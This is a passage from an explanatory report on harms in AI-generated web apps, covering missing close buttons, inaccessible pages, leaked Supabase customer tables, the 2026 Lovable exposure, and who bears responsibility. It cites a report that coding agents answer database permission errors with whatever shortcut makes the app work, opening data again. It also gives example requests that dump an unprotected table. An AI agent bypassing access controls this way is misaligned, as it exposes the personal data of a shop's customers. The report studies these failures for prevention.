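A page can also be harmful because some customers can't operate it. Suppose the assistant adds the missing close button to the shop's sign-up window, but draws it as a small cross with no text attached. The owner can now close the window with one click, but a blind customer who uses a screen reader, a program that reads the page aloud, may hear only "button" and not know what it does. If the window responds only to a mouse, someone who navigates by keyboard can't close it at all.

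The usual fix takes little work. The assistant can give the button a hidden label, "Close", that a screen reader will announce, and let the Escape key close the window. Neither change affects how the page looks, so an owner checking the preview wouldn't notice whether the assistant had made them.

Accessibility should be easier to measure than deception because a published standard, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, sets criteria that a page either meets or fails. A tester can measure the contrast between text and background or try to complete a purchase without a mouse. The security studies and the audits of shop pages did neither, so they don't show how often generated pages exclude disabled customers.

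Imteyaz and colleagues' tests give some indirect reason for concern. Most of the tools left out nearly all the behaviour that a task implied without stating it, and keyboard control is usually implied in this way. But this is an inference, because the tests covered a different kind of requirement. Models have also been trained on a great deal of accessible code, and modern components often come with labels and keyboard controls built in, so a model that uses them could do better than a hurried human developer.

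As with deceptive design, a useful test would also need a human baseline, since many human-made sites have unlabelled buttons and faint text too.

### Whether unrelated products share the same flaws

The case for treating these harms as systemic depends on the same flaws appearing in otherwise unrelated products. Zhao makes the strongest version of this claim in Georgia Tech's announcement, arguing that because millions of developers use the same models, an attacker who finds a pattern in one AI-written project "can scan for it across thousands of repositories".

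There is good evidence that the same kinds of flaw recur. The models Veracode tested come from competing companies, yet on average they do well on SQL injection and badly on cross-site scripting and log injection. The log injection score has stayed at about 12% in every round of testing, even as the models changed. In the audit of live applications, each of the three most common problems appeared in more than half of the products, although the products varied widely in purpose and size.

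Zhao's argument also depends on how similar the faulty code is, however. A single attack can work on thousands of sites only if the faulty code is nearly the same on all of them. Two shops can both have broken access control because of different mistakes, and an attack on one would then be useless against the other. The audit sorted vulnerabilities by type and cause but did not report how often two applications had matching lines. The Georgia Tech announcement doesn't give a count of repeated patterns either.

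The evidence on shared software components is slightly more direct. The audited collection relied heavily on the same few, including React for building pages and Tailwind CSS for styling them. A flaw in one could affect many sites at once. But human developers use them widely too, and popular components may well be safer than code a model writes from scratch, because more people inspect them.

Shin and colleagues give a layout example in which models produced a sparse, minimalist page for a Japanese audience and justified it as a cultural preference, although Japanese web design tends to favour dense information. The example shows how a model's default can override local custom, but the paper analyses risks and doesn't measure how often this happens.

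Two other kinds of repetition would be especially dangerous. If a model wrote the same demo password or secret key into many applications, anyone who learned it could get into all of them. If a model often invented the same name for a nonexistent software package, an attacker could publish a malicious package under that name and wait for projects to install it. The audit found both exposed secrets and invented technical details, but did not report whether the same ones appeared in unrelated projects.

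Recurrence alone also can't show that AI is the cause, because human programmers have kept making the same mistakes for decades. That is why OWASP can publish a list of the ten leading web security risks. To show that models make software more uniform, researchers would have to find that the mistakes in AI-written products resemble each other more closely than the mistakes in human-written ones do.

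## The case for changing the model's defaults

Supporters of changing the model's defaults want model developers to act first by fixing harmful defaults, which are harmful patterns that a model produces when nobody has asked for them. For example, if a model tends to leave the close button off sign-up pages, the company that trained it can correct the mistake once, instead of each shop owner trying to catch it separately. The other main views give the job to coding tools and hosts, to the company that releases the product, or to regulators and outside auditors.

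### Why start with the model developer

The model filled in the details that the shop owner's request left open, and the model's developer is best placed to change how it does that. Most other parties can only catch the results one page at a time.

The company that develops a model can also correct it without anyone else's help. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 to reduce teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". ChatGPT users didn't have to install anything or even notice the phrases to get the change. That update was to the model's conversation, but an update that made a model include close buttons in the code it writes could reach people in the same way.

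One correction does not reach every product, though. Pages already online keep their faults, and companies can go on using an old model. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026, it did not change its API, the connection through which other companies' software uses its models, so an app builder that relied on either model could keep using it.

The argument for changing the defaults is most persuasive when the user is a novice. Chen and colleagues point out that missing elements are especially hard to notice because people must already know what a complete page contains. A shop owner can see a garish button and ask for a plainer one, but won't ask for a privacy notice unless they know the page needs one. A model developer can pay designers and security specialists to write down such requirements once. It can also send a model the same request a thousand times and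 find a fault that appears in only one page out of 50.

### What researchers want developers to do

Krauß and colleagues call on OpenAI and its competitors to treat deceptive design like other illegal or unethical activities, such as tax evasion, scams and building weapons. Models often refuse to help with those activities. Refusing would also work if a shop owner asked for fake reviews, but a request for a sign-up page is reasonable and the model should carry it out. The model's developer therefore has to get it to build a better page, for example one that doesn't leave out the close button.

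Their longer-term proposal goes much further. They would keep all knowledge of how an interface can steer people's behavior out of models, including the use of urgency and the fear of missing out. They worry about what they call computational deceptive designs, which a model could invent from scratch or tailor to someone as they use a site. For example, a shop's software might detect that a customer is in a hurry and rearrange the page to exploit it.

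After their study, the team asked ChatGPT for completely new kinds of deceptive design. It displayed a warning, then produced eight. One put a five-second countdown on a trivial choice, such as whether to swipe for a free trial. The designs suggest that a model can do more than copy the shops in its training data, although they were partly variations on known patterns and perhaps no real site uses them yet.

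Chen and colleagues make three more modest proposals. The first is a built-in "UI integrity" policy, which would add values such as autonomy, transparency, fairness and privacy to every request for a user interface (UI). The shop owner wouldn't have to know about these values or ask for them. In the team's own tests, a similar prompt somewhat reduced the number of deceptive components.

The second is a warning when someone asks for a high-risk component, with a checklist for that component. A checklist for a deal banner would cover countdowns, limited-time claims and missing or hidden prices. The warning should be easy to provide because the request usually names the component, and people who only want a search panel wouldn't see it.

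The third is a stated reason for each important design choice, along with an interactive walk-through of the page. For the shop owner, the walk-through would probably be more useful than the reasons. The owner would see the window appear after a customer fills the cart and would find no way to close it. A written explanation could be wrong, as Imteyaz and colleagues found.

### Where a developer can intervene

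The first place a developer can intervene is the training data. They can remove pages with deceptive designs, or label them so that the model learns to tell them apart from good ones. But a filter would have to judge an enormous number of pages, often without knowing whether their claims were true. If it removed every page with a countdown, it would also remove pages for sales that really end at the stated time. Adding good examples, such as sign-up forms with a clear exit and a privacy notice, may be easier than finding all the bad ones.

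In preference training, which comes later, people or another model compare answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. Reviewers could consistently favour the page that a customer can close. But they could make things worse if they judged pages by screenshots, or from the shop's point of view. Most participants in the shoe shop study were happy with pages full of deceptive patterns, and reviewers like them would teach a model to produce more. To avoid this, reviewers would need to use each page as a customer would.

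A system prompt is quicker to change, because the developer only has to write new instructions. App builders also write their own instructions, which might push the model towards more sales, but a model developer can give its own instructions priority. OpenAI (2025) explains in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, that it may add system messages to API requests and that these outrank an app builder's instructions.

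The developer can also put a filter between the model and the user. This separate program inspects the finished code and sends it back for another attempt if it finds a fault, such as a pop-up that can't be closed or a line that inserts a visitor's text into the page as code. A filter adds delay and will raise some false alarms. It may also check only the file the model just changed and miss faults that depend on the rest of the project.

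Finally, the developer can test a new model before release by having it build thousands of pages and counting the faults. Testing shows whether the other measures have worked and lets the developer hold back a model that does badly, but it doesn't fix the faults. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests that measures how well models follow OpenAI's published rules. A developer could add tests of sign-up pages to a similar set once it had decided what a model should include in those pages.

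Developers can also act after release. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. The same approach would work for a harmful default only if the monitoring could detect it.

### What OpenAI's published rules cover

One of the Model Spec's absolute limits, which OpenAI calls red lines, is that OpenAI will not allow people to use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. When thousands of shops use a window that traps customers, some of the effects are the same. But the red line is about what people use a model for, and the shop owner isn't trying to manipulate anyone.

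The Spec's rules for interpreting requests fit the case better. OpenAI tells its models to consider the likely preferences of everyone with a stake in a request, including third parties, and to assume that users want roughly what a reasonable person would want. A reasonable shop owner presumably wants customers to be able to buy shoes even if they decline a membership. On this reading, including the close button is part of doing the job properly, and the model can add it without lecturing the user about ethics.

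Under another part of the Spec, a model given an incomplete request should usually make an attempt, state its assumptions and mention what further information would help. For the sign-up page, which lacks a privacy notice, that would mean asking how the shop will use the addresses. A login page that lets in anyone with a customer's email address seems to be what the Spec calls an execution error, where the model understands the task but makes a mistake carrying it out.

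Fake reviews are harder to classify. The usage policy that Krauß and colleagues quote banned false reviews under a rule against "intentionally deceiving or misleading others". That rule applied to ChatGPT's users, and the study's participants hadn't intended to deceive anyone. OpenAI explains in the Spec that breaches of its usage policies are hard to prevent through the model's behaviour, because they depend on what people do with the content afterwards. This is a fair point about sample reviews, which an owner might replace before the shop opens, but it doesn't apply to a missing close button, because that fault is already in the code.

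The Spec's approach to honesty leaves a similar gap. In one of its examples, the model may invent an unemployment figure for a piece of writing because the user can't reasonably expect the figure to be true. A shop owner may likewise understand that the reviews on a draft page are made up, but the customers who read them later will not.

OpenAI's promises about its own conduct also do not cover the shop's customers. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it intends to optimise its models' responses for the user's benefit, rather than for revenue or for time on site that does the user no good. But the user here is the shop owner, who could easily ask the model to maximise the time that customers spend on the site. Chen and colleagues gave their models this instruction as one of several business goals.

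These rules describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow them. It has revised the Spec since October 2025, and the main changes it lists for December 2025 and August 2026 concern teenagers, false premises and clarity about what a model can do. A specific rule for interfaces would be easier to train and test than a broad principle about manipulation. It could require every pop-up to have a visible way to dismiss it, unless the user asks to leave that out.

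### Objections to acting at the source

A developer can fix the clearest cases of deception even if, as one objection goes, nobody can draw a clean line between persuasion and deception. Few people would defend invented reviews, a cart that won't let customers remove an item or a window they can't dismiss, so a developer could start with those and leave button colours alone. Other cases are harder, because even instructions meant to help customers can backfire. When Chen and colleagues told models to make a page's functions highly visible, some produced sales banners in vivid colours, with visibility given as the justification. A developer that tried to remove every persuasive feature would end up with dull pages and annoyed shop owners.

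The proposal to remove psychological knowledge is much harder to defend. Krauß and colleagues admit that a model without it could no longer improve interfaces by, for example, making them easier to start using or more inclusive. It would also be worse at finding and repairing deceptive designs, since false urgency is hard to recognise without knowledge of urgency. Models are already imperfect at such repairs. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4o, when told to make parts of websites less manipulative, removed the code behind possible deceptive patterns in 45% of cases and sometimes added new ones.

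Knowledge of manipulative design can serve opposite purposes, as knowledge of shoplifting can. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, a shopkeeper asks about common shoplifting methods, and the ideal response lists some, although a thief could use the same list. Removing knowledge of manipulative design from a model completely would also be very hard, because it appears in psychology textbooks, marketing advice and customer complaints. Changing what the model builds by default would avoid most of these problems. It wouldn't stop someone who deliberately asks for a manipulative page, but it would help a shop owner who never wanted one.

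A business may also have a lawful reason for a design that looks harmful. A wine shop may need to block visitors until they confirm their age, and a wholesaler may sell only to members. Such cases are a good argument against a ban, but a weak one against a default that the business can change.

The effect of a default depends on how easily it can be overridden. OpenAI distinguishes guidelines, which a model may set aside because of hints in the context, from user-level defaults, which it may set aside only when explicitly instructed. If including a close button on a sign-up window were a guideline, a request for more sign-ups might be enough for the model to leave it out. If it were a user-level default, a wholesaler who wanted a window that nobody can close would have to ask for one, and an ordinary shop owner would keep the button. Fake reviews call for a firmer rule, because a business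 has no good reason to publish them.

OpenAI makes a commercial argument for leaving businesses "broad latitude": those who impose overly restrictive rules on their users will be less competitive. This argument works when customers can see the restriction and go elsewhere. It is weaker when a harmful design brings in more sign-ups, or when customers don't know that strangers can read their data. Shop owners may also prefer a model whose pages sell more, so a model developer that changes its defaults alone could lose customers to competitors. It may therefore lack a strong reason to fix a default even though it can.

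The last objection concerns models that anyone can download, such as the two OpenAI released in August 2025 for teams that want to run and customise models on their own computers. Whoever runs such a model can train it further, replace its system prompt and leave out any filter, and the developer can't recall copies already downloaded. The developer of such a model should therefore build good defaults into its training, because a system prompt or filter on the developer's servers won't come with the download.

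Someone determined to build deceptive shops could still undo that training. But doing so takes effort and a motive, and the shop owner with the faulty sign-up page has no motive to remove a close button. A more realistic worry is that a company retraining a downloaded model to raise sales could weaken its good defaults by accident.

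## The case for checks in coding tools and hosting platforms

When a shop owner clicks "publish" in an app builder, the company that runs the builder can examine the whole application, including the pages, the database and the settings that connect them. The company also knows that the shop is about to go live and can refuse to publish it. A developer whose model runs inside someone else's tool usually has none of these advantages. For this reason, some people want coding tools, app builders and hosts to do the checking.

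They also doubt that novices can do it themselves. "I don't think it's feasible to educate the whole world around security," Dor Zvi, who runs the security firm Red Access, said in Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). His mother builds apps with Lovable and probably doesn't think about who should have access to what.

A host can also protect sites that are already online, which a better model can't do. In December 2025, Next.js' *Security Advisory* (2025) disclosed a flaw that could let attackers run their own code on the servers of websites built with a popular framework. According to Vercel's *React2Shell Security Bulletin*, the hosting company had already set up firewall rules for all its customers to block known attacks, and it put a warning in the dashboard of any customer whose live site was vulnerable.

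### Safe starting settings

Safe starting settings protect a shop even if nobody thinks about security. Suppose the app builder keeps the shop's customer list in Supabase, a database service that Lovable and Bolt often use. The shop's page then fetches data by sending requests straight from the customer's browser to the database. To greet customer number 42 by name, it might send this:

```
/rest/v1/customers?select=first_name&id=eq.42
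```

Anyone can see such a request with the tools built into an ordinary browser. It carries a key, but that key is public by design and keeps nobody out. The protection is supposed to come from row-level security, a rule in the database on which rows each visitor may read. If the table has no such rule, a stranger can change the request to this:

```
/rest/v1/customers?select=*
```

The asterisk selects every column, and the request covers every row because it doesn't include a customer number. The database sends back the name, email address and home address of everyone who has signed up.

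In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) describes doing this to a site built with Lovable and getting about 500 email addresses. Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, and a colleague then wrote a program that tried the same thing on 1,645 sites from Lovable's public showcase. It found exposed data on 170 of them, about one in ten. The program tested only homepages, so it would have missed tables that a site uses only after login. Two months later, Palmer also wrote to the first site's database, adding a record marked "paid" without paying.

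Supabase used to make every new table reachable from the browser as soon as someone created it. That was convenient when a person reviewed each change, but Supabase's *Tables not exposed to Data and GraphQL API automatically* (2026) explains that AI tools now create many tables with no human looking. Under the new setting, a table stays closed until someone opens it, and the stranger's request gets the reply "permission denied". To let customers see their own details, the assistant has to write something like this:

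```
grant select on public.customers to authenticated;
alter table public.customers enable row level security;
create policy "customers read their own row"
  on public.customers for select to authenticated
  using (auth.uid() = user_id);
```

The first line lets logged-in customers query the table, and the second turns on row-level security. The rest compares the customer's identity with each row's owner, so customer 42 gets one row and a stranger gets none.

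Under the new default, if the assistant forgets a step, the page fails and somebody has to fix it. Previously, the shop would have worked while leaking its customer list. Supabase's error message includes the command that would open the table, so that an AI agent can correct itself, but an agent that ran only that command, without turning on row-level security, would expose the list again. This is a realistic worry because OpenSourceMalware's *Security Anti-Patterns Caused by AI Coding Tools* describes agents that respond to a permission error with whatever shortcut gets the app working.

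Supabase scheduled the change for 30 May 2026 for new projects and 30 October for existing ones. Tables created before the change keep their old permissions, so an older shop's customer list stays open until someone restricts access to it.

### Scanning while the assistant writes

A tool can also inspect code as the assistant produces it, when mistakes are easy to correct. If the assistant puts a secret key into a page that customers will download, the tool can move the key to the server before anything else depends on it. v0's *Security* describes how v0 analyses generated code before running it, warns about settings that would expose a secret to the browser, and can move the affected code to the server.

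Some evidence suggests that such help works. Bolt's *Security belongs in the platform, not in your backlog* cites research by the security company Endor Labs, in which AI agents chose safe software packages 20% of the time on their own and 57% of the time with security tools. Even with the tools, the agents did not choose safe packages 43% of the time. Both companies sell security features.

Early scans also run on unfinished work. The assistant may create the customer table in one step and write its access rule in the next, so a warning between the two would be pointless. Bolt argues for scanning after the owner finishes making changes and before they publish.

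### The release gate

A release gate is a check that code must pass before it goes online. When the shop owner clicks "publish", the platform tests the complete application, sorts any problems by severity and stops the release if one is critical. The owner can then ask the assistant for a fix and try again.

To check the customer table, the gate could read the database's access rules, or it could send the same request a stranger would and see whether any records come back. Sending the request gives better evidence because it doesn't depend on interpreting the rules correctly. But the gate also has to account for which tables the owner wants to be public. Everyone should be able to read the table of shoes for sale, and a gate that treated it like the customer table would wrongly block the shop. Owners therefore need a way to explain or override a finding.

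Vercel makes v0 and hosts the sites people build with it. In August 2025, Vercel's *When code is written by AI, secure defaults must be the foundation* reported that v0 had blocked more than 17,000 deployments in 30 days because they exposed secrets. Over a thousand would have revealed Supabase keys and addresses, and about another thousand, keys to paid AI services. The total probably overstates the danger, because the most common keys were for Google Maps, reCAPTCHA, EmailJS and PostHog, which all issue keys that websites normally place in the browser.

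### The Lovable exposure of 2026

From 3 February to 20 April 2026, anyone with a Lovable account and a link to someone else's public project could read its source code and the owner's whole conversation with the assistant. The fault was in Lovable's own servers, not in code it had generated for customers. According to OpenSourceMalware, the servers checked that a visitor was logged in but not that the visitor owned the project. Lovable's *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026) says the company removed this access during 2025 and then accidentally restored it in a later change.

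These conversations can be as sensitive as the code. A researcher who posts on X as @weezerOSINT pointed out that people paste error logs into them, discuss their business and share passwords. The Stack's *Lovable spews user data, says chats were meant to be publicly accessible* quotes the researcher's account. The researcher reported the problem on 3 March through HackerOne, which handles vulnerability reports for Lovable, and went public on 20 April because the problem was still there.

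Some of the exposed source code contained database passwords, so the leak could also harm the customers of Lovable's customers. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reports that one affected project belonged to Connected Women in AI, a Danish nonprofit. Its exposed records included people's names, job titles, LinkedIn profiles and customer numbers from its payment service.

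The researcher said in the first post that the exposure affected every project from before November 2025, while Lovable says it never affected private projects. The researcher also found that a project from April 2026 was protected while an older one by the same developer was not, and concluded that Lovable had fixed the flaw only for new projects. Going by Lovable's account, the newer project may instead have been protected because new projects had been private by default since November 2025. Either way, a great many older projects were public, because Lovable had let only paying users make their projects private.

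Lovable's explanation changed several times. It first wrote, "We did not suffer a data breach" (Dharampal-Hornby, 2026, *Lovable denies mass data breach*), and blamed its unclear documentation of what "public" meant. Later that day it said that HackerOne had closed the reports because it thought the access was intended. Two days later, Lovable accepted responsibility for the closures as well. HackerOne had been following outdated instructions from Lovable, so nobody on the company's security team had seen any of the reports, the earliest of which was from 22 February.

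Lovable fixed the flaw within two hours of the matter becoming public. It also began making nearly all existing public projects private, which is a safer default.

In its April statement, Lovable wrote that it should have recognised sooner that many customers took "public" to mean that people could visit their finished app. The company has been much less willing to accept blame for faults in the apps themselves. NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the official US record of the flaw that Palmer reported, notes that Lovable disputes it because each customer "accepts a responsibility over protecting the data of their application".

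The company took a similar position in February 2026, when the researcher Taimur Khan found 16 vulnerabilities in an education app that Lovable had showcased. The app's login check blocked people who had logged in and admitted people who hadn't, and it exposed more than 18,000 users' records. A Lovable spokesperson said in TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps* that every project gets a free scan before publication and that developers decide whether to act on its recommendations.

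That division is reasonable for a professional developer who understood the warning and ignored it. It is much less reasonable for someone who chose Lovable because they can't read code, especially when Lovable's own assistant wrote the faulty check.

Other companies also point to the customer's choice. In May 2026, Red Access told Axios that it had found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other files from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, about 5,000 of them with sensitive company data. One hospital's app held summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, answered that people can make an app private with one click. But Red Access said that some of the tools made apps public by default, and users are unlikely to change that setting if they don't know their app is public. Lovable and Base44 fairly complained that Red Access hadn't given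 them the addresses of the apps, so they couldn't check the findings.

### What the main tools checked by late 2026

Most of the large app builders now offer some security check around publication, but few stop an ordinary owner from publishing anyway. The table below compares Lovable's documentation with v0's, Replit's *Project Security Center*, Bolt's *Check your project's security* and Vercel's *New deployments of vulnerable Next.js applications are now blocked by default*.

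| Tool | What starts a check | What happens to a critical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Lovable | Opening the publish window starts checks of database rules, known flaws in packages and any access for outside AI assistants. A full review of the code usually waits for a request or a schedule. | The owner can "publish anyway". Administrators can turn on a block, which is on from the start only in new Enterprise workspaces. |
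| Replit | The tool checks files as its assistant changes them, and scans again before publication. | A setting determines whether Replit blocks publication until someone fixes or dismisses the problem, or only records it. |
| Bolt | The owner starts a full audit on a paid plan, or a database check on any plan. | Bolt fixes most problems itself and lists the rest. Its guide describes no block. |
| v0 | The tool analyses all generated code before running it. | v0 warns about exposed secrets, and Vercel reports blocking deployments that contain them. |
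| Vercel | Every new deployment triggers a check for the Next.js flaw. | The deployment fails unless the owner changes a setting whose name begins with "DANGEROUSLY". |

Replit's Enterprise customers can require its blocking setting for every app, but Replit's guide doesn't specify whether the setting is on by default. Owners on Bolt can also have every app reviewed before it goes live, but they have to turn this on once, according to Bolt's *Security that keeps up with you*. *Security scanner*, from the smaller app builder Sticklight, describes a tool that flags critical problems but never blocks publication.

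Lovable's automatic block therefore goes first to large companies, the customers most likely to have their own security staff. The shop owner is the administrator and only member of their workspace, so they would have to switch on a block that applies only to them.

Vercel's rule is the clearest example of a host refusing a release by default. It covers one known flaw in one framework and applies to all sites with that flaw, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

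None of these guides lists deceptive design among the things a tool checks. Lovable's full review has seven categories, from sign-in to payments, and Bolt's audit has six. They mainly cover what an attacker or a dishonest visitor could do to the app, not what the app does to an honest customer. Bolt checks that visitors can't skip a required step, a test that the sign-up window without a close button would pass.

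Lin proposes building such checks into tools like Cursor and v0, though the idea is still a research plan. The checks would flag deceptive patterns during generation and test, for example, whether cancelling a membership is as easy as joining. The plan also includes a severity score, with one point for a nagging pop-up, three for forced registration and five for slipping an extra item into the cart. Lin intends the score to rank tools, but a release gate could use the same scale to block the worst patterns and only warn about the mild ones.

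### Objections to relying on the tools

The companies that would run these checks make money when people build quickly. Lovable reached $10 million in annual recurring revenue within two months, according to The Next Web, and a check that rejected half its users' first attempts probably wouldn't have helped. In June 2026, Lovable (2026) replaced a scan that took several minutes with one that takes 10 to 15 seconds. The quick scan doesn't look for logic flaws, such as the backwards login check in Khan's case. A deeper scan can find them, but it takes two to four minutes and is optional.

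Speed matters for safety as well as sales, because people tend to skip a check that annoys them. Still, four minutes is a short wait for a shop that will hold thousands of home addresses. Safe default settings largely avoid the conflict between speed and safety, since a closed database table takes no longer to create than an open one. Vendors have an incentive to leave out the slower checks, which is a good reason to want some pressure from customers or the law.

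An owner may also assume that an app is secure because it passed a scan. Palmer complained that Lovable's 2025 scanner gave "a false sense of security" because it checked only whether a table had any access rule, so a rule that let everyone in would have passed. Lovable's current check does flag such a rule. OpenSourceMalware says assistants often make a subtler mistake, writing a rule that lets every logged-in customer read every other customer's row.

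Lovable warns in its documentation that its checks can't guarantee security and that the customer remains responsible. But it lets owners publish a "Trust center" page of security facts about their app, which it describes as informational and not a certification. Someone deciding whether to give the app their home address may well miss that distinction. The number of real flaws the scanner misses varies a good deal between kinds of harm, so a clean result deserves more trust for some harms than for others.

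Finally, people can take their code elsewhere. Lovable lets owners export a project to GitHub, and someone who uses Cursor can publish with any host or on their own server. A gate in the app builder has no effect on code that has left it. The shop owner is unlikely to do this, though, and some protections don't depend on the tool that wrote the code. Vercel's block applies to any site deployed there, and Supabase's closed tables stay closed whether a person, Lovable or Cursor created them. Neither would help an owner who moved both the site and its database to a private server.

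## The case for holding whoever releases the code responsible

Lovable lets the shop owner "publish anyway" after a warning. People who think whoever releases the code should answer for it give that click more weight than anything the model or the app builder did earlier, because the owner, or a developer working for the owner, decided to release the page to customers.

### What the releasing company decides

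The owner usually sets the goal. If a model adds a membership window because the owner asked for more sign-ups, the owner could have asked for a quick way to buy shoes instead. This argument is weaker when the owner didn't ask for more sign-ups and the model added the window anyway, but the owner has other advantages over everyone else involved.

One reason to hold whoever releases the code responsible is that they know the business. In a shoe shop session run by Krauß and colleagues, ChatGPT added a money-back guarantee to the page. In another, it suggested loyalty points, "even if imaginary for now". Only the owner knows whether the shop will refund unhappy customers or whether its sale really ends on Friday. Krauß and colleagues point out that such promises can also hurt the shop if it can't keep them, so the owner has a selfish reason to read the page.

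The shop also keeps any extra membership fees the window brings in. If someone else pays for the harm, the shop profits from trapping customers and has little reason to test the page.

Finally, the owner can decide not to publish, however the code was made. Even if someone has retrained the model or moved the code out of the app builder, somebody still has to put the site online. Customers also know the name of the shop but wouldn't know which model to complain about.

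### Whether an assistant is a tool like any other

Programmers have long been responsible for code their tools helped produce, and many see no reason to treat AI differently. Linus Torvalds created the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and still leads its development. According to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), he answered critics of AI-written code in October 2026 by pointing to compilers, assembler and a text editor. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for the processor, and a programmer who ships a broken program can't normally blame the compiler.

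The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* take a similar approach, covering both a function written by a chatbot and a fix suggested by an older, non-AI script.

But a coding assistant, unlike a compiler, can add a membership window that nobody asked for. *Code provenance*, from the computer emulation project QEMU, separates code generators from tools that make predictable changes specified by the user, such as a spell checker. A coding assistant makes many choices that its user never specified, so its output needs more checking than a compiler's.

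Calling the assistant a tool also doesn't absolve the company that made it. A carpenter is responsible for a badly built staircase, but the saw's manufacturer is responsible if the blade flies off. The comparison supports holding the shop that releases the code responsible, but it is a weak argument for holding only the shop responsible.

### How open-source projects apply the rule

Open-source projects have had to work out what this responsibility means in practice because strangers constantly send them code. At a 2025 meeting, Linux kernel maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, agreed that human accountability was non-negotiable. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the resulting policy came out with Linux 7.0.

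Every change to the Linux kernel needs a "Signed-off-by" line, in which a person certifies their right to contribute the code. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* says that AI agents "MUST NOT" add this line. The human who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code, check that it complies with the licence, sign it and take "full responsibility for the contribution". An assistant that finds a bug should try to reproduce it and must write and test a fix, but it must never send anything itself.

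The kernel developers have argued much more about disclosure. In September 2026, the Linux kernel policy was still that contributors should add an "Assisted-by: LLM" tag when AI had helped. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, had defended the tag in July. He didn't care about its wording, but wanted to know when to evaluate a change differently than if only a person had written it.

The maintainers dropped the tag in October, but they still want to know how a contributor made a change, according to a report by the news site LWN quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post. They now want that information in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of changes, instead of in the project's permanent record. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) therefore overstates the decision by making it sound like the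 end of disclosure.

Fedora, which makes a version of Linux, requires disclosure when a significant part of a contribution comes unchanged from an AI tool. *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* (Brooks, 2025) states, "The contributor is always the author and is fully accountable". Fedora also holds the person who accepts a contribution accountable for that decision, even if an automated system carries it out, and it doesn't let AI be the sole judge of a contribution's merits.

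QEMU's published policy is to decline any contribution believed to contain AI-generated content, mainly for legal reasons. Contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code, and QEMU's developers don't see how anyone can do that for a model's output while its copyright status is unsettled. Any exception would still need a human signature, by which the author "takes responsibility for the entire contents of the patch". Fedora and QEMU apply much the same principle, that people must vouch for what they submit, but disagree about whether anyone can vouch for AI-written code.

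Other projects that refuse AI have different reasons. The Zig programming language's *Code of Conduct* bans AI even for translation and spelling. Willison (2026) quotes Loris Cro of the Zig Software Foundation, who explains that the project spends time on imperfect contributions to help new contributors. A newcomer who only passes the reviewer's comments to a model learns little from the review.

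Refusal is uncommon. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, looked for AI policies in the 2,000 most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and added those of 36 well-known projects and organisations. They found 281 policies:

| Rule for AI-assisted contributions | Share of policies |
|---|---|
| Permit or encourage AI-written code | 83.3% |
| Forbid AI-written code | 14.9% |
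| Require a high level of human involvement, such as review or testing | 67.3% |
| Require disclosure | 48.8% |
| Make the human contributor accountable | 43.4% |

None of the policies exempted contributors from accountability, though more than half didn't mention it. The policy for the social network software Mastodon calls the human contributor "the sole party responsible". At the other extreme, the small project gemini-voyager tells contributors they needn't fully understand every line their agent writes.

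Someone else reads a kernel contributor's code before accepting it, and can reject it. Of the 188 measures against poor AI contributions that Hora and colleagues counted, 91 involved closing the submission with little or no review and 39 involved banning or blocking the person who sent it. Nobody reviews the shop owner's code this way, and the owner can approve a page without having looked at it.

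Responsibility also means less in these projects than it might for a shop. A contributor has to explain and fix the code, and perhaps suffer some embarrassment. But the kernel's licence disclaims any warranty, so taking "full responsibility" doesn't mean promising to compensate users. The policies are therefore a good model for deciding who checks the code and who answers for it, but they don't settle who should pay for harm.

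### What the contract leaves with the shop

App builders also hold whoever publishes responsible, as Lovable did over the exposed customer databases, and in their case the rule protects the company that wrote it.

OpenAI's ban on false reviews could have a similar effect. If a participant in the shoe shop study had published the reviews ChatGPT invented, OpenAI could have pointed to a rule that the participant had unknowingly broken.

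Some AI companies offer an indemnity, a promise to cover certain legal costs or losses for a customer. In 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to defend some of their paying customers against copyright claims over AI-generated material. That could help a shop if a photographer claimed that the model had copied a picture, but not if the shop's customers complained that strangers had read their home addresses, because that isn't a copyright claim.

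A contract between the shop and the app builder can't by itself cancel the claims of the shop's customers, who never agreed to it. It mainly affects whether the shop can get money back from the app builder. If the terms rule that out, a shop owner who relied on the app builder's security scan could bear the whole cost of a flaw the scan missed.

### The developer and the company

The kernel's rule of one human signature is harder to apply fairly in a larger company, where the developer who instructs the assistant may not be the person who sets the sales target or approves the release. A kernel contributor can decide not to send a change, but an employee who refuses to build a sign-up window may lose their job.

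Chen and colleagues summarise earlier research on why designers go along with deceptive design. Some recognise the ethical problem but lack the influence or support to address it, and the people with power in the organisation often give users' needs a low priority. When a company measures success only by business results, deceptive design becomes almost inevitable. It can then become a habit, especially in teams that have learned little about it.

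Krauß and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Nelissen and Funk in which some designers said they had knowingly ignored harmful side effects because clients refused to change their requirements, or because they had a duty to their employer to "do as they're told". Two of the shoe shop participants reasoned the same way when they blamed the shop owner.

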